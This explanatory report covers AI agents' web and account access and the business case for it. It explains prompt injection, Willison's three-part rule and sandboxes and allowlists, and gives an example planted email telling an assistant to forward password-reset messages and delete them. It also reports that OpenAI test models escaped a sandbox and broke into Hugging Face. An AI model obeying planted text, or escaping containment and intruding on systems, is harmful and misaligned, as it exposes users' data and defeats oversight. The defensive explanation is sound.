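# Why companies give AI systems internet access and platform integration, and how they weigh the security risk

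## What does it mean to connect an AI system to the internet or a platform, and who decides?

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever text it receives. On its own, the model can only take in text and produce text. Companies connect it to the outside world through ordinary software. When the model's output contains a request to open a web page or search a mailbox, that software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A system that repeats this loop many times in pursuit of a goal is called an AI agent, though the term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges this in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) and applies the term to any system that pursues a goal for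 its user with the help of outside tools.

Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that people wrote out the permitted actions of older automation, such as ad-buying programs and trading bots, so an observer could mostly list in advance what it might do. An AI agent chooses its intermediate steps as it goes, so nobody can list them all beforehand. But a company can still decide in advance what the agent can access.

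A user might ask an AI assistant to replace her broken bicycle light with the same model for less than €40. To do the whole job, the assistant has to find the old receipt in her mailbox, compare prices on several shops' sites and pay one of them. Similar products exist. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested that users ask the agent to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI's newer agent Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, has its own browser and connects to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express in *OpenAI’s Dots explained*; Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI offer rivals. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers. Those in the United States also got Wallet, which completes a purchase once the user approves it, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*.

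### The steps of access

Without a connection, the assistant can explain how bright a bicycle light should be and read a receipt that the user pastes in. It cannot look up today's prices or anything else that changed after its training. Its mistakes can affect the world only through what the user does with its answers.

The next step is to let the assistant search stored web pages. The AI developer keeps copies of a large part of the public web on its own computers, and the assistant searches those. OpenAI offers this option to organisations with strict rules on data. In *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, OpenAI recommends it for general research, but not for finding the latest information or proving what a page contained on a given day. Copies may be old, and often have no date to show their age. Pages that require a login, change with each visitor or come from sites that block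 copying may be missing. The assistant can now read reviews of the bicycle light and find shops that have stocked it, but the price it finds may be last month's.

Live internet access means that the system can send requests to real websites. The assistant can see the current price, check whether the light is in stock, and try any public address that the user gives it. Live access also lets data out, which is easy to miss because fetching a page looks like reading. To fetch a page, a program sends the page's address to the site's computer, and that address can contain almost any text, such as a name, a password or a line from an email. Whoever runs the site can then read that text in the computer's log. This is why ChatGPT's optional high-security setting, Lockdown Mode, limits browsing to stored copies. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026)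 that no live request then leaves its network, so browsing should not be able to carry sensitive data to an attacker.

To reach a private account, an AI system needs a connector, a link that lets it read or act in another service, such as a mailbox or a customer database. OpenAI calls its connectors "apps". The user signs in to an account, reviews the permissions, and can then ask ChatGPT to find a file in Google Drive or look up a message in Slack. In the bicycle light errand, this step lets the assistant find the receipt itself. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, some users can set up a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives, even when nobody is at the keyboard, and ChatGPT can use what it has read in a connected account to word its web searches. Private material may therefore shape requests sent to outside services.

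At the last step the system acts in those accounts by sending mail, changing files or placing orders. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes how ChatGPT showed a reporter the exact message it was about to send. After the reporter clicked "Allow", the email arrived within seconds, but without its attachment. Users can choose how often ChatGPT asks for permission, from every time to, for some apps, never, but OpenAI requires a separate confirmation for every financial trade. These prompts catch some errors, but a mistake at this step can take effect before the user notices it. An order for the wrong light, for example, may already have shipped.

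Real products mix the steps. Dots may use its browser and connected apps on a task the user has set, but may only read when it does background research without a task, as The Indian Express reported. Voorhees (2026) tried the agent in its first week and reported in *OpenAI’s Dots* that it started with access only to its own virtual computer, then asked permission for each additional tool as his tasks required it.

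### Planted instructions and the three-part rule

With each new source, the assistant reads more text written by strangers. This is dangerous because a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from everything else it reads. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text in a page, email or file, and the AI system mistakes it for instructions from its user. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, explains the mechanism in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The software around the model joins the user's request and the retrieved page into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the model has no dependable way to tell where each part came from. If a page contains an instruction to email the user's private data to some address, the assistant may well do it. The attack does not always work, because models vary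 from run to run and developers train them to resist, so assessing the danger means measuring how often attacks succeed.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term more broadly, calling a user's own malicious input "direct" prompt injection and instructions planted in content the model reads "indirect". Planted text is what makes access a security question, because the person who sends the instruction is not the person it harms. OpenAI warns in *Lockdown Mode* that planted text can also arrive without a live connection, in a stored page or an uploaded file, and still make the answer wrong.

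Willison's essay contains the rule of thumb that much of the field now uses. An attacker can steal data when one system combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send data out.

An attacker can steal data with a planted instruction only if the AI system has access to the data, receives the instruction, and has a way to send the data out.

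Under the rule, an assistant can have all three parts before it is able to send a message or buy anything. Stored pages bring in untrusted content, the live web adds a way to send data out through the addresses of the pages the system requests, and reading the mailbox adds private data. A mailbox with permission to send is enough even without the web, since strangers can write to it, it holds private messages, and mail can leave from it. Willison imagines an email in which the sender addresses the assistant directly, claims to pass on the user's wishes, and asks it to forward password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them from the inbox.

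The Frontier Model Forum presents a ban on combining all three parts as one proposed remedy, useful for higher-risk cases while research on more robust models continues, but warns that the ban may make an agent less useful. It suggests that an email agent could handle only mail from trusted senders, open only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients. Willison was stricter, still holding in June 2026 that removing one part was the only solution, and that the ability to send data out was by far the easiest part to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI applies similar reasoning in its advice to administrators about connectors. Reading from a trusted app gives an attacker something to steal but little means of getting it out, while writing is riskier, especially where an outsider might see the result.

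The rule covers only data theft. A sentence planted in a product review can steer the assistant towards an overpriced bicycle light, which costs the user money without leaking any data. The assistant can also order the wrong light when no attacker is involved.

Companies respond with access controls, which limit the data, sites or actions an AI system may use. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program or agent can reach, so a bad command damages the sandbox and not the user's own machine. An allowlist is a list of approved sites or services, and everything else is blocked. Willison noted in January 2026 that Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work from the AI developer Anthropic, by default sends web traffic only to domains on such a list. The two controls are separate, and a sandbox can have internet access. Dots, for example, runs on a cloud computer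 separate from the user's device and browses the live web from there. Both controls apply regardless of what the model does. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the same planted instruction may do little inside a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions, but may expose data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

### Who decides

An AI system's operator is the company that decides what the system may access. The operator is either an AI developer, which builds the model or agent and offers it to users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or a platform owner, which runs the shop, workplace tool, phone system or social network that the AI system connects to, as Google does with Gmail.

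A connector needs the consent of the AI developer and the platform owner, and usually of others too. For a company that uses Microsoft's Outlook with ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* says that some actions require a Microsoft permission that the company's own Microsoft administrator must grant. An administrator of the ChatGPT workspace must also switch on the particular action, and can choose to allow new read actions automatically while keeping new write actions off. Access to Gmail through ChatGPT likewise depends on the permissions of the Google account and the settings of the workspace, according to OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a responsibility shared by developers, the companies that deploy agents, toolmakers, host sites and merchants, and users. Users and administrators have real choices, but only among the options that the AI developer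 and the platform owner provide.

Some companies run both an AI system and a platform. Google builds the Gemini assistant and runs Gmail, and Microsoft offers the Autopilot agent and runs Outlook. A company that owns a platform does not always give its own assistant more access to it. When the TechRadar reporter asked Gemini to send an email, it replied that it could not send messages or access the accounts to do so.

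Together, operators face three decisions. One is what the product may do for its users. In the bicycle light example, the AI developer must decide whether the assistant may open the mailbox and the live web in the same task, which shops it may visit, and whether it may pay without asking. The user gains convenience from each permission but bears much of the loss if an outsider abuses it.

A laboratory must also decide what its own models may reach while they are still in training or under test. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Engadget) describes the replacement as an "offline world" of indexed and cached web material. Anthropic had also recently ended live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access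 during training of advanced AI models* (TechCentral.ie). The worry was what the agents themselves might do, even without planted text. OpenAI wanted safeguards against unreleased models taking unapproved actions online, according to *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (Business Standard); in July its test models had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement came within a month of OpenAI launching a product that browses the live web for paying customers.

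The platform owner makes the remaining decision, which is whether to let in agents made by other companies. With a connector, the owner defines the permissions and can refuse them. An agent with a browser doesn't need the owner's agreement. Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords that the user keeps in ChatGPT's Password Manager or in 1Password, as Ortiz reported, so the agent may reach the checkout of a shop that has never dealt with OpenAI. The shop's owner can then try to detect and block the agent, even if its user and developer have authorized it. In explaining why some pages are missing from its stored web, OpenAI lists the usual obstacles as robots.txt (a file that states what automated visitors may fetch), software that blocks bots, and login pages. Login pages do little to stop an agent that can sign in.

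## What do platforms earn by joining AI to user data for recommendation and personalisation?

Online shops, social networks and film services were feeding personal data to AI systems long before anyone connected an AI assistant to an email account. They use it in recommenders, systems that choose what to show each customer. Recommenders provide the best measurements of what personal data earns. An online shop may sell millions of products but have room for only a handful on a phone screen. If a customer looked at bicycle helmets last week, a bicycle light is a better use of that room than a garden chair, but the shop can only know this if it recorded what she looked at.

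### From clicks to a ranking

*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written from inside the company, reports that Netflix recorded what each member watched, at what time of day, on which device and where in the app they found it. Netflix also recorded the recommendations that each member saw but did not play.

The recommender uses these records to predict which products a customer will like among those she hasn't tried. One classic method, matrix factorisation, starts from a table with a row for every customer and a column for every product. Nearly all the cells are empty because each customer tries only a small part of the catalogue. The method gives every customer and every product a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a high score where the customer liked the product. Suppose each list has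 two numbers, which happen to track interest in cycling and in gardening. A customer with (0.9, 0.1) and a bicycle light with (0.8, 0) give a score of 0.72, while the same customer and a garden chair with (0, 0.9) give 0.09. The program finds the numbers that best reproduce the recorded behaviour, without being told about cycling or gardening, and uses them to fill the empty cells.

Newer models re-estimate a customer's tastes from the sequence of her past actions, much as a language model works from the text so far, so their predictions can change as soon as she does something new.

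A large shop cannot run its most thorough model on every product each time someone opens the app, so a fast method usually cuts the catalogue to a shortlist and a slower model then ranks it. Netflix added a stage that chose and ordered rows of titles, such as suspenseful films or titles similar to one the member had watched. In 2015, an algorithm selected about 40 rows for a homepage from tens of thousands of possible ones. Netflix then added the member's next actions to its record.

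A better ranking makes money in different ways depending on what the company sells. A shop earns its margin or commission when a customer buys something she would otherwise not have found. An advertising business earns more from the same screen space. *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) studies a mobile advertising network in a large Asian country where advertisers pay only for clicks and users clicked on about 0.9% of the ads they saw. At that rate, an ad that pays 50 cents per click brings in an average of 0.45 cents each time it appears. If better matching raised clicks by a tenth, that would rise to almost 0.5 cents without showing users more ads.

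A subscription service receives the same fee however much a member watches, so a better ranking earns more only if it keeps people subscribed. Netflix's consumer research suggested that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of looking for something to watch, and that the risk of them leaving the service then rose substantially.

### What happened when Alibaba switched off personal data

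Counting clicks on recommended products exaggerates what a recommender earns, because some of those customers would have found the product anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) tested this on Amazon browsing data. It examined products that had a sudden surge of visitors while demand for the products recommended beside them was otherwise steady. The recommendations caused only about a quarter of the clicks they received, and the paper describes even that share as a likely overestimate.

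The cleanest way to measure what personal data is worth to a platform is to withhold it from a random group of customers and see what they do. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. It covered 555,800 customers who opened the homepage on a day in summer 2019 when no sales promotion was running. Half received the normal recommendations. For the other half, the same algorithm ran without demographics or any record of past browsing, clicks and purchases, so it relied mostly on each product's popularity.

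According to CKGSB (2024), the lead author's business school, the number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 products filled 90% of the slots. Customers clicked on 1.1% of the products they saw, compared with 4.5% in the other group. Sales from homepage recommendations fell by 81%.

Summaries of the study usually repeat that figure, but it covers only one route to a purchase. Customers who saw nothing they wanted could still use the search bar, which worked as before. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, tracked the same customers' searches. The first two columns below give its results, and the last combines the two using the averages it reports.

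| Change without personal data, per customer | Homepage recommendations | Search | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | −33% | +7% | −13% |
| Clicks | −84% | +6% | −40% |
| Orders | −86% | +7% | −9% |
| Value of sales | −81% | +6% | −5% |

The homepage produced only about 13% of what customers in the normal group spent through the two routes, so even a collapse there had a limited effect on the total. Extra searching also made up for about half of the lost sales. The 5% is a rough estimate because few people buy on any one day and order sizes vary a lot. The data are consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of about 11%. The fall in orders is more certain.

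Without personal data, the homepage showed customers more than four times as many groceries and household goods, which almost anyone might buy, and 91% fewer clothes. Customers then searched for clothes 9% more, and they typed longer and more specific queries in categories that had interested them before. People who already knew what they wanted found it by searching. The recommender mostly helped by prompting purchases that customers had not planned and by showing them sellers they would not have searched for. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales, compared with 79% for the leading sellers. Purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns, according to a summary by USC Marshall (2023).

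The experiment tested the harshest restriction for a very short time. Over months, a platform without personal data could shrink the loss by redesigning its homepage or making the search bar more prominent, but bored customers might also leave for a competitor, which would increase it. Three of the main paper's five authors worked for Alibaba, which has an interest in showing that privacy rules are expensive, though random assignment makes the basic result hard to dispute.

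### Company figures from Netflix and Meta

Netflix's best-known figure is its own estimate from 2015, when Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that they thought personalisation and recommendation together saved the company more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations. Each member who stays goes on paying, and Netflix does not have to recruit a replacement. Netflix had 65 million members at the time, so $1 billion comes to about $15 per member per year. The paper does not show the calculation behind the estimate.

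A more recent study of Netflix, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), is easier to check, although it measures viewing and not money. It modelled what two million American members chose to watch from about 7,000 titles, then estimated how much engagement would fall if Netflix replaced its recommender. Engagement would fall by 4% with matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier, by 12% if everyone were shown the most popular titles, and by 16% with random recommendations. These are model predictions, and five of the six authors worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it. However, they tested the model against a real experiment that randomly changed how often members saw different kinds of title, and it predicted how viewers would switch between titles fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86.

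The 12% at Netflix and the 81% at Alibaba both come from replacing personal recommendations with popular items, but they are percentages of different totals. The Netflix figure covers all viewing on the service, including titles that members searched for, so it should be compared with Alibaba's 5% fall in total sales or 9% fall in orders.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has the most money at stake. Nearly all its income comes from advertising, which depends on how many ads people see and how much advertisers will pay for each. Better recommendations of posts and videos keep people in the apps for longer, so Meta can show them more ads, and better matching of ads to users raises the price of each ad. In October 2025 Meta (2025) attributed its advertising results largely to better AI ranking. Time spent had risen by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads within a year, and video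 time on Instagram by more than 30%, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement* (2025).

By July 2026 Meta was using language models to rank content. MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that Meta had run every public Instagram post and short video through a language model to identify its topic, and that its largest update yet to short-video ranking raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Pilots that used language models to understand users' preferences increased the in-app actions advertisers wanted by 1%. Other improvements in ad ranking contributed to an 8.3% rise in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% rise in conversions, which are purchases or other results the advertiser wanted.

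In the third quarter of 2026, the number of ads Meta showed rose by 10% and the average price per ad by 14% (Meta, 2026). Together these increases account for almost all of the 26% growth in its advertising revenue, which reached $63.06 billion according to ABP Live's *Meta Q3 Earnings* (2026). Meta's finance chief said that AI investment was already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue. This is plausible, but the company's accounts don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Meta also gained users in that period, and in July it had attributed part of the rise in ad prices to a stronger economy and exchange rates. By the middle of 2026, advertisers were spending more than $75 billion a year through its automated advertising tools, but they would have spent some of that with Meta anyway.

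### What one per cent is worth

Most improvements to a recommender are small, but they can be worth millions of dollars a year to a large platform. A hypothetical shop with 2 billion visits a year, a 3% conversion rate (the share of visits that end in an order) and an average order of $50 takes 60 million orders worth $3 billion. A 1% gain in conversion, from 3% to 3.03%, adds 600,000 orders and $30 million in sales. If the shop keeps 25 cents of every dollar after paying for the goods, it earns an extra $7.5 million every year, while the cost of the better model hardly depends on how many people use it.

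The Alibaba results show that the shop could earn far less than the $7.5 million expected from a 1% rise in total sales. If the 1% gain applies only to sales from homepage recommendations, and these are 13% of the total, the extra sales are $3.9 million. If about half of those only replace purchases that customers would have made through search, $1.8 million remains, and the shop earns less than $0.5 million, about one-sixteenth of the $7.5 million.

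Published results often don't show how much platforms earn from recommendation and personalisation. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reviews company tests, including one at the travel site Booking.com where a new ranking method raised conversion by 4.4%. In a test at eBay, a new algorithm led users to add 89% more items to their wish lists, but those additions may not lead to sales. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that most such tests last less than three weeks, so they can measure clicks but not whether customers stay. Netflix ran its tests for two to six months and often found that a change increased use of one part of the product by taking viewing from another. When half the members stayed, Netflix needed about 2 million members in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in retention.

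Small gains are worth having for a company as large as Meta, even after heavy discounting, because one per cent of its advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $630 million.

### Assistants as a new source of personal data

A recommender has to infer what people want from their clicks, while users tell an AI assistant what they want, often with the reason, the budget and the deadline. At Alibaba, search produced about 87% of the spending in the two routes from the few words customers typed. A conversation with an assistant is much longer than a search query, so it is probably worth a good deal to an advertiser.

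Meta was the first large platform to act on this. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see in its apps. Someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups or an ad for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for advertising, and it left the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the initial change. Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users by late 2025, and MarketBeat reports that daily users grew by 60% after Meta rebuilt it around a new model. Meta does not state in its published results how much advertising revenue the chats have added.

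In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on data Google already held from a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search activity, if the user switches it on. Google offered the feature first to paying subscribers in the United States, so the early income came from subscription fees. An assistant that can find a tyre size in an old email is also harder to leave, because a rival would have to start without that data.

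OpenAI, by contrast, started with a popular assistant and no advertising business. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, a feature OpenAI calls memory. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for users of the free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. It matched ads to the subject of the conversation and could also use earlier chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. OpenAI said that ads would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see the conversations.

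Meta also sells conversation directly. Its Business Agent, which answers customers on a company's behalf in WhatsApp and Messenger, was serving more than a million businesses a week in July 2026. Revenue from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions was most of a category that reached $1 billion in that quarter, against $59.4 billion from advertising. (Agents that complete purchases are a separate source of income.)

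### Does more data keep paying?

The case for connecting an assistant to another account assumes that each new kind of data adds something. Mosaffa and Rafieian tested this assumption with location data, using 10.3 million ad views from 2015 by 439,157 users. They reweighted the ad network's records to estimate how many clicks four ways of choosing ads would have received. Choosing by context alone, such as the type of app and the time of day, raised estimated clicks by 20% over the network's actual practice. The gain was 29% with exact location added, 30% with each user's past behaviour added instead, and 41.5% with all three.

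These averages combine results that changed as a user saw more ads. For the first one or two ads, the network had almost no data on the user's behaviour, and nearly all the gain from targeting came from location. Between about 5 and 25 ads, location and behaviour together did better than either alone. After 25 ads, location added little. The network showed a new ad every minute, so a person's exact location lost most of its value to the advertiser within half an hour of use. The privacy risk does not decline in the same way, since a few location points can be enough to identify someone.

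A company that follows this finding would collect location data only briefly. Few companies have a reason to stop if storage is cheap and users bear part of the loss from a leak. The result also comes from old data on one network, and the two kinds of data it covers turned out to overlap. Conversations may overlap less with clicks. For example, a user may tell an assistant that she is expecting a baby before her purchases show it.

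Better models can also extract more from data a company already has. Netflix gained 4 per cent more engagement from a decade of work on its algorithms, a gain the company considers economically large. Meta uses language models to analyse the content of public posts, which improves the match between posts and viewers without adding any personal information about the viewer.

Some methods need less personal data. Half of the gain in the advertising study came from context alone. In one Netflix test, suggestions similar to the series *House of Cards* did better when they gave more weight to popularity, although the set that gave it less weight looked more relevant. Personal data can also stay on the device. Google's phone keyboard learns to suggest the next word by training on users' phones, which send back changes to the model but not the typed text. This works well for a keyboard but is less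 useful to a shop, which has to know what customers bought in order to deliver it.

Users and regulators can also limit the supply of data. In an experiment in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, people were less willing to share their data, and asked a higher price for it, when they considered that the recipient could resell it. They seemed to object to someone else profiting, and fear of exposure to more recipients did not explain their reluctance. Users may object in the same way to an assistant that shows ads based on what they confide in it.

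Under legal pressure in Europe, Meta offers users there a version of its services with less personalised ads. Meta (2025) warned investors in October of that year that changes imposed by the European Commission could significantly reduce its European revenue, perhaps within the quarter. Meta had reason to stress the cost because it was negotiating with the regulator, and its worldwide revenue kept growing by more than 25% a year through the autumn of 2026. But companies can be sued for misleading investors, so Meta probably does believe that a substantial part of its European revenue depends on personal data.

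## What do companies earn by letting AI systems browse and act?

Companies that sell AI agents earn most of their money from the people and businesses that use them, whereas advertisers pay for Meta's recommenders. Giving agents access to websites and accounts can raise that income in several ways. Usage fees from businesses already bring in billions of dollars, while commissions on purchases made inside a chat window have brought in very little.

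### Answers from the live web

Companies rarely charge separately for the fresher answers that come from web search. They hope better answers will bring users back and persuade some to subscribe.

Perplexity, a start-up founded in 2022, built its business on an assistant that searches the internet and writes answers with their sources attached, as NDTV describes in *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas Says "Don't Talk Finances"* (2026). The basic version is free, and paid plans add deeper research and higher limits. The Russian outlet РБК, citing the Financial Times, reported in *Рост доходов ИИ-стартапа Perplexity оценили в 50% за месяц* (2026) that in March 2026 the service had about 100 million monthly users and its plans cost $20 to $200 a month.

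Perplexity had started that year with annualised revenue of less than $250 million, or at most about $2.50 a year for each monthly user. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace, so it is larger than actual revenue when a company is growing.) OpenAI has a similar problem, since only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* (2026).

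### Finished tasks

Perplexity grew much faster after it began selling an agent that carries out tasks, in addition to its service that answers questions. The agent, Perplexity Computer, launched in early 2026. It breaks a job into steps and sends each to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and heavy users pay extra. Annualised revenue rose by 50% in a month, to more than $450 million in March, then passed $750 million by August and $1 billion in November. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive, credits the agent with much of the increase, according to NDTV Profit's *'We Don't Talk About Finances'* (2026). Perplexity has not published detailed accounts. It also bought some of its growth by giving customers of the Indian phone company Airtel a free year of its Pro plan and committing about $400 million in cash and shares for distribution through Snapchat.

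Companies can charge more for a finished task than for an answer because buyers compare the price with the cost of an employee's time. If a programmer costs $80 an hour, an agent that reliably saves her five hours is cheap at $20. Programming was the first large market for such agents. Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025.

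Office work brings in much less per person so far. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Yet these are the people most likely to want an agent to have access to their mailbox, calendar and customer database, while a programming agent can do much of its work inside a folder of code. Income that depends on access to private accounts may therefore be much smaller than total income from agents.

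Anthropic expects office work to catch up with coding. It released a preview of Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, in January 2026, and said businesses adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. In September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product, so that users can ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation.

### Charging by use

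AI developers usually charge businesses by the token, and agents use far more tokens than chats do. A model keeps no memory between steps, so the software has to resend the record of the task at each step.

Suppose a developer charges $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes. A chat question with 2,000 tokens to read and 500 to write costs 2.25 cents. Now suppose an agent needs 30 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, mostly text from web pages. The model rereads the whole record at each step, so it reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 60,000 at the last. Over the whole task it reads 930,000 tokens, which cost $4.65. Writing 200 tokens at each step brings the total to $4.80, more than 200 times the price of the chat. Developers commonly give a large discount on text that the model has already processed. With a 90% discount, the task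 costs about 89 cents, still about 40 times as much as the chat.

Without the discount, a task with twice as many steps costs nearly four times as much. Web access itself also increases the bill, because the customer pays for the text of every page the agent opens. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, one of the firm's analysts says that customers deploy more agents to complete more steps, each task uses more tokens, and the extra cost to the customer becomes revenue for Anthropic. Under a flat subscription, a longer task adds to the developer's costs but not its revenue.

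Anthropic's share prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, gives the best figures on charging for use. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). Charges for use made up about 80% of that, or roughly $13 billion (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, 2026). Anthropic calls this pricing "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to remain the source of the substantial majority of its revenue. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier.

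The $13 billion covers every paid use of Claude, including software that other companies build on the model and agents that never open a web page. It measures how well charging by use works, but gives only an upper limit on revenue from browsing and acting.

Anthropic also spent 55% of its revenue in the half-year, or $8.95 billion, on computing and infrastructure. It made an operating loss of $693 million over that period, despite its first operating profit in the second quarter, which Understanding AI noted in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, after growing 144% in the second, according to the research firm Sacra.

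Customers can object when each step an AI system takes adds to their bill. In June, an AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The figure may be exaggerated, because the story is second-hand and the sum would be at least an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue that spring. But Matt Rogers, the head of the company Mill, told Axios there was a growing risk that businesses would move to cheaper models.

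Anthropic says that customers pay about 40% less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. After a cut of that size, a developer has to sell two-thirds more tasks to earn the same revenue. This gives the developer a reason to look for new kinds of work, many of which need access to more accounts and sites.

### Connectors and the cost of leaving

A business that connects an assistant to its mailboxes, files and customer records has to review permissions, set rules and train staff. It may have to repeat much of this work if it changes supplier. This makes the connectors valuable to an AI developer even when it charges nothing for them. OpenAI opened its connection to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar to all ChatGPT plans in October 2026, according to *Versioonimärkmed* (2026), the Estonian edition of its release notes.

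Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol, a free standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. It defines how an AI system gets a list of the data and actions another service offers, and how it uses them. Without a standard, connecting five assistants to 200 services could take 1,000 separate connectors. With the protocol, each service needs one "server" and each assistant needs one "client", for a total of 205 pieces of software.

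OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted the protocol in 2025. That December, Anthropic handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers at the time, and over 97 million monthly downloads of the kits programmers use to build them. The downloads include automatic ones, so the number of programmers is far smaller. Neither count measures how often agents use the servers or how much money they bring in.

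In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues that a company might build such a standard and give it away because people are more likely to use agents that can deal with many other services, which benefits every developer. But a shared standard also makes connectors less effective at keeping customers, who can use a rival's model with the same servers. Chan notes that companies may have a reason to make their systems less compatible to keep users, though he had seen no evidence of this in agent protocols.

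The evidence on how locked in customers are to their AI suppliers is mixed. In a Zapier poll of 500 American executives, 47% of enterprises said they would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Zapier sells software that links business apps, so it has an interest in the answer, and a sudden shutdown is much harder to cope with than a planned move to another supplier.

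For every $100 that a group of Anthropic's customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the group was spending roughly $900 by September 2026, even counting those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That shows strong demand, but many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

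### Commissions on purchases

If an assistant completes a purchase, its developer can ask the shop for a share of the price. OpenAI tried this in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy and other shops without leaving ChatGPT. The shop took the payment and handled delivery and returns.

Walmart offered about 200,000 products through OpenAI's checkout feature from November 2025. Shoppers using it were about a third as likely to buy as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026). This was not a controlled comparison, because the two routes covered different products and people who click through to a shop may be keener to buy. Still, a shop that sells this much less through a chatbot has little reason to also pay a commission.

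Walmart executive Daniel Danker blamed the company's low sales through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout on the way the feature split up a shopping trip. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that customers feared buying items one at a time would bring them five separate boxes, and that many already had other things in their Walmart basket. Etsy also saw few sales, though it valued the visitors that ChatGPT sent to its site.

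The Decoder reported that only about a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools in early 2026. OpenAI had to set up each retailer by hand, and by February it still had no system for collecting US state sales taxes.

In March 2026 OpenAI dropped in-app checkout as a separate product, saying it "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", according to a statement quoted in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026). ChatGPT now mainly helps people find and compare products, and shops complete the sale themselves. Walmart put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Shoppers sign in to their Walmart account and pay in Walmart's system, so Walmart controls the sale. Some or all of the commission that OpenAI had counted on now stays with its partners.

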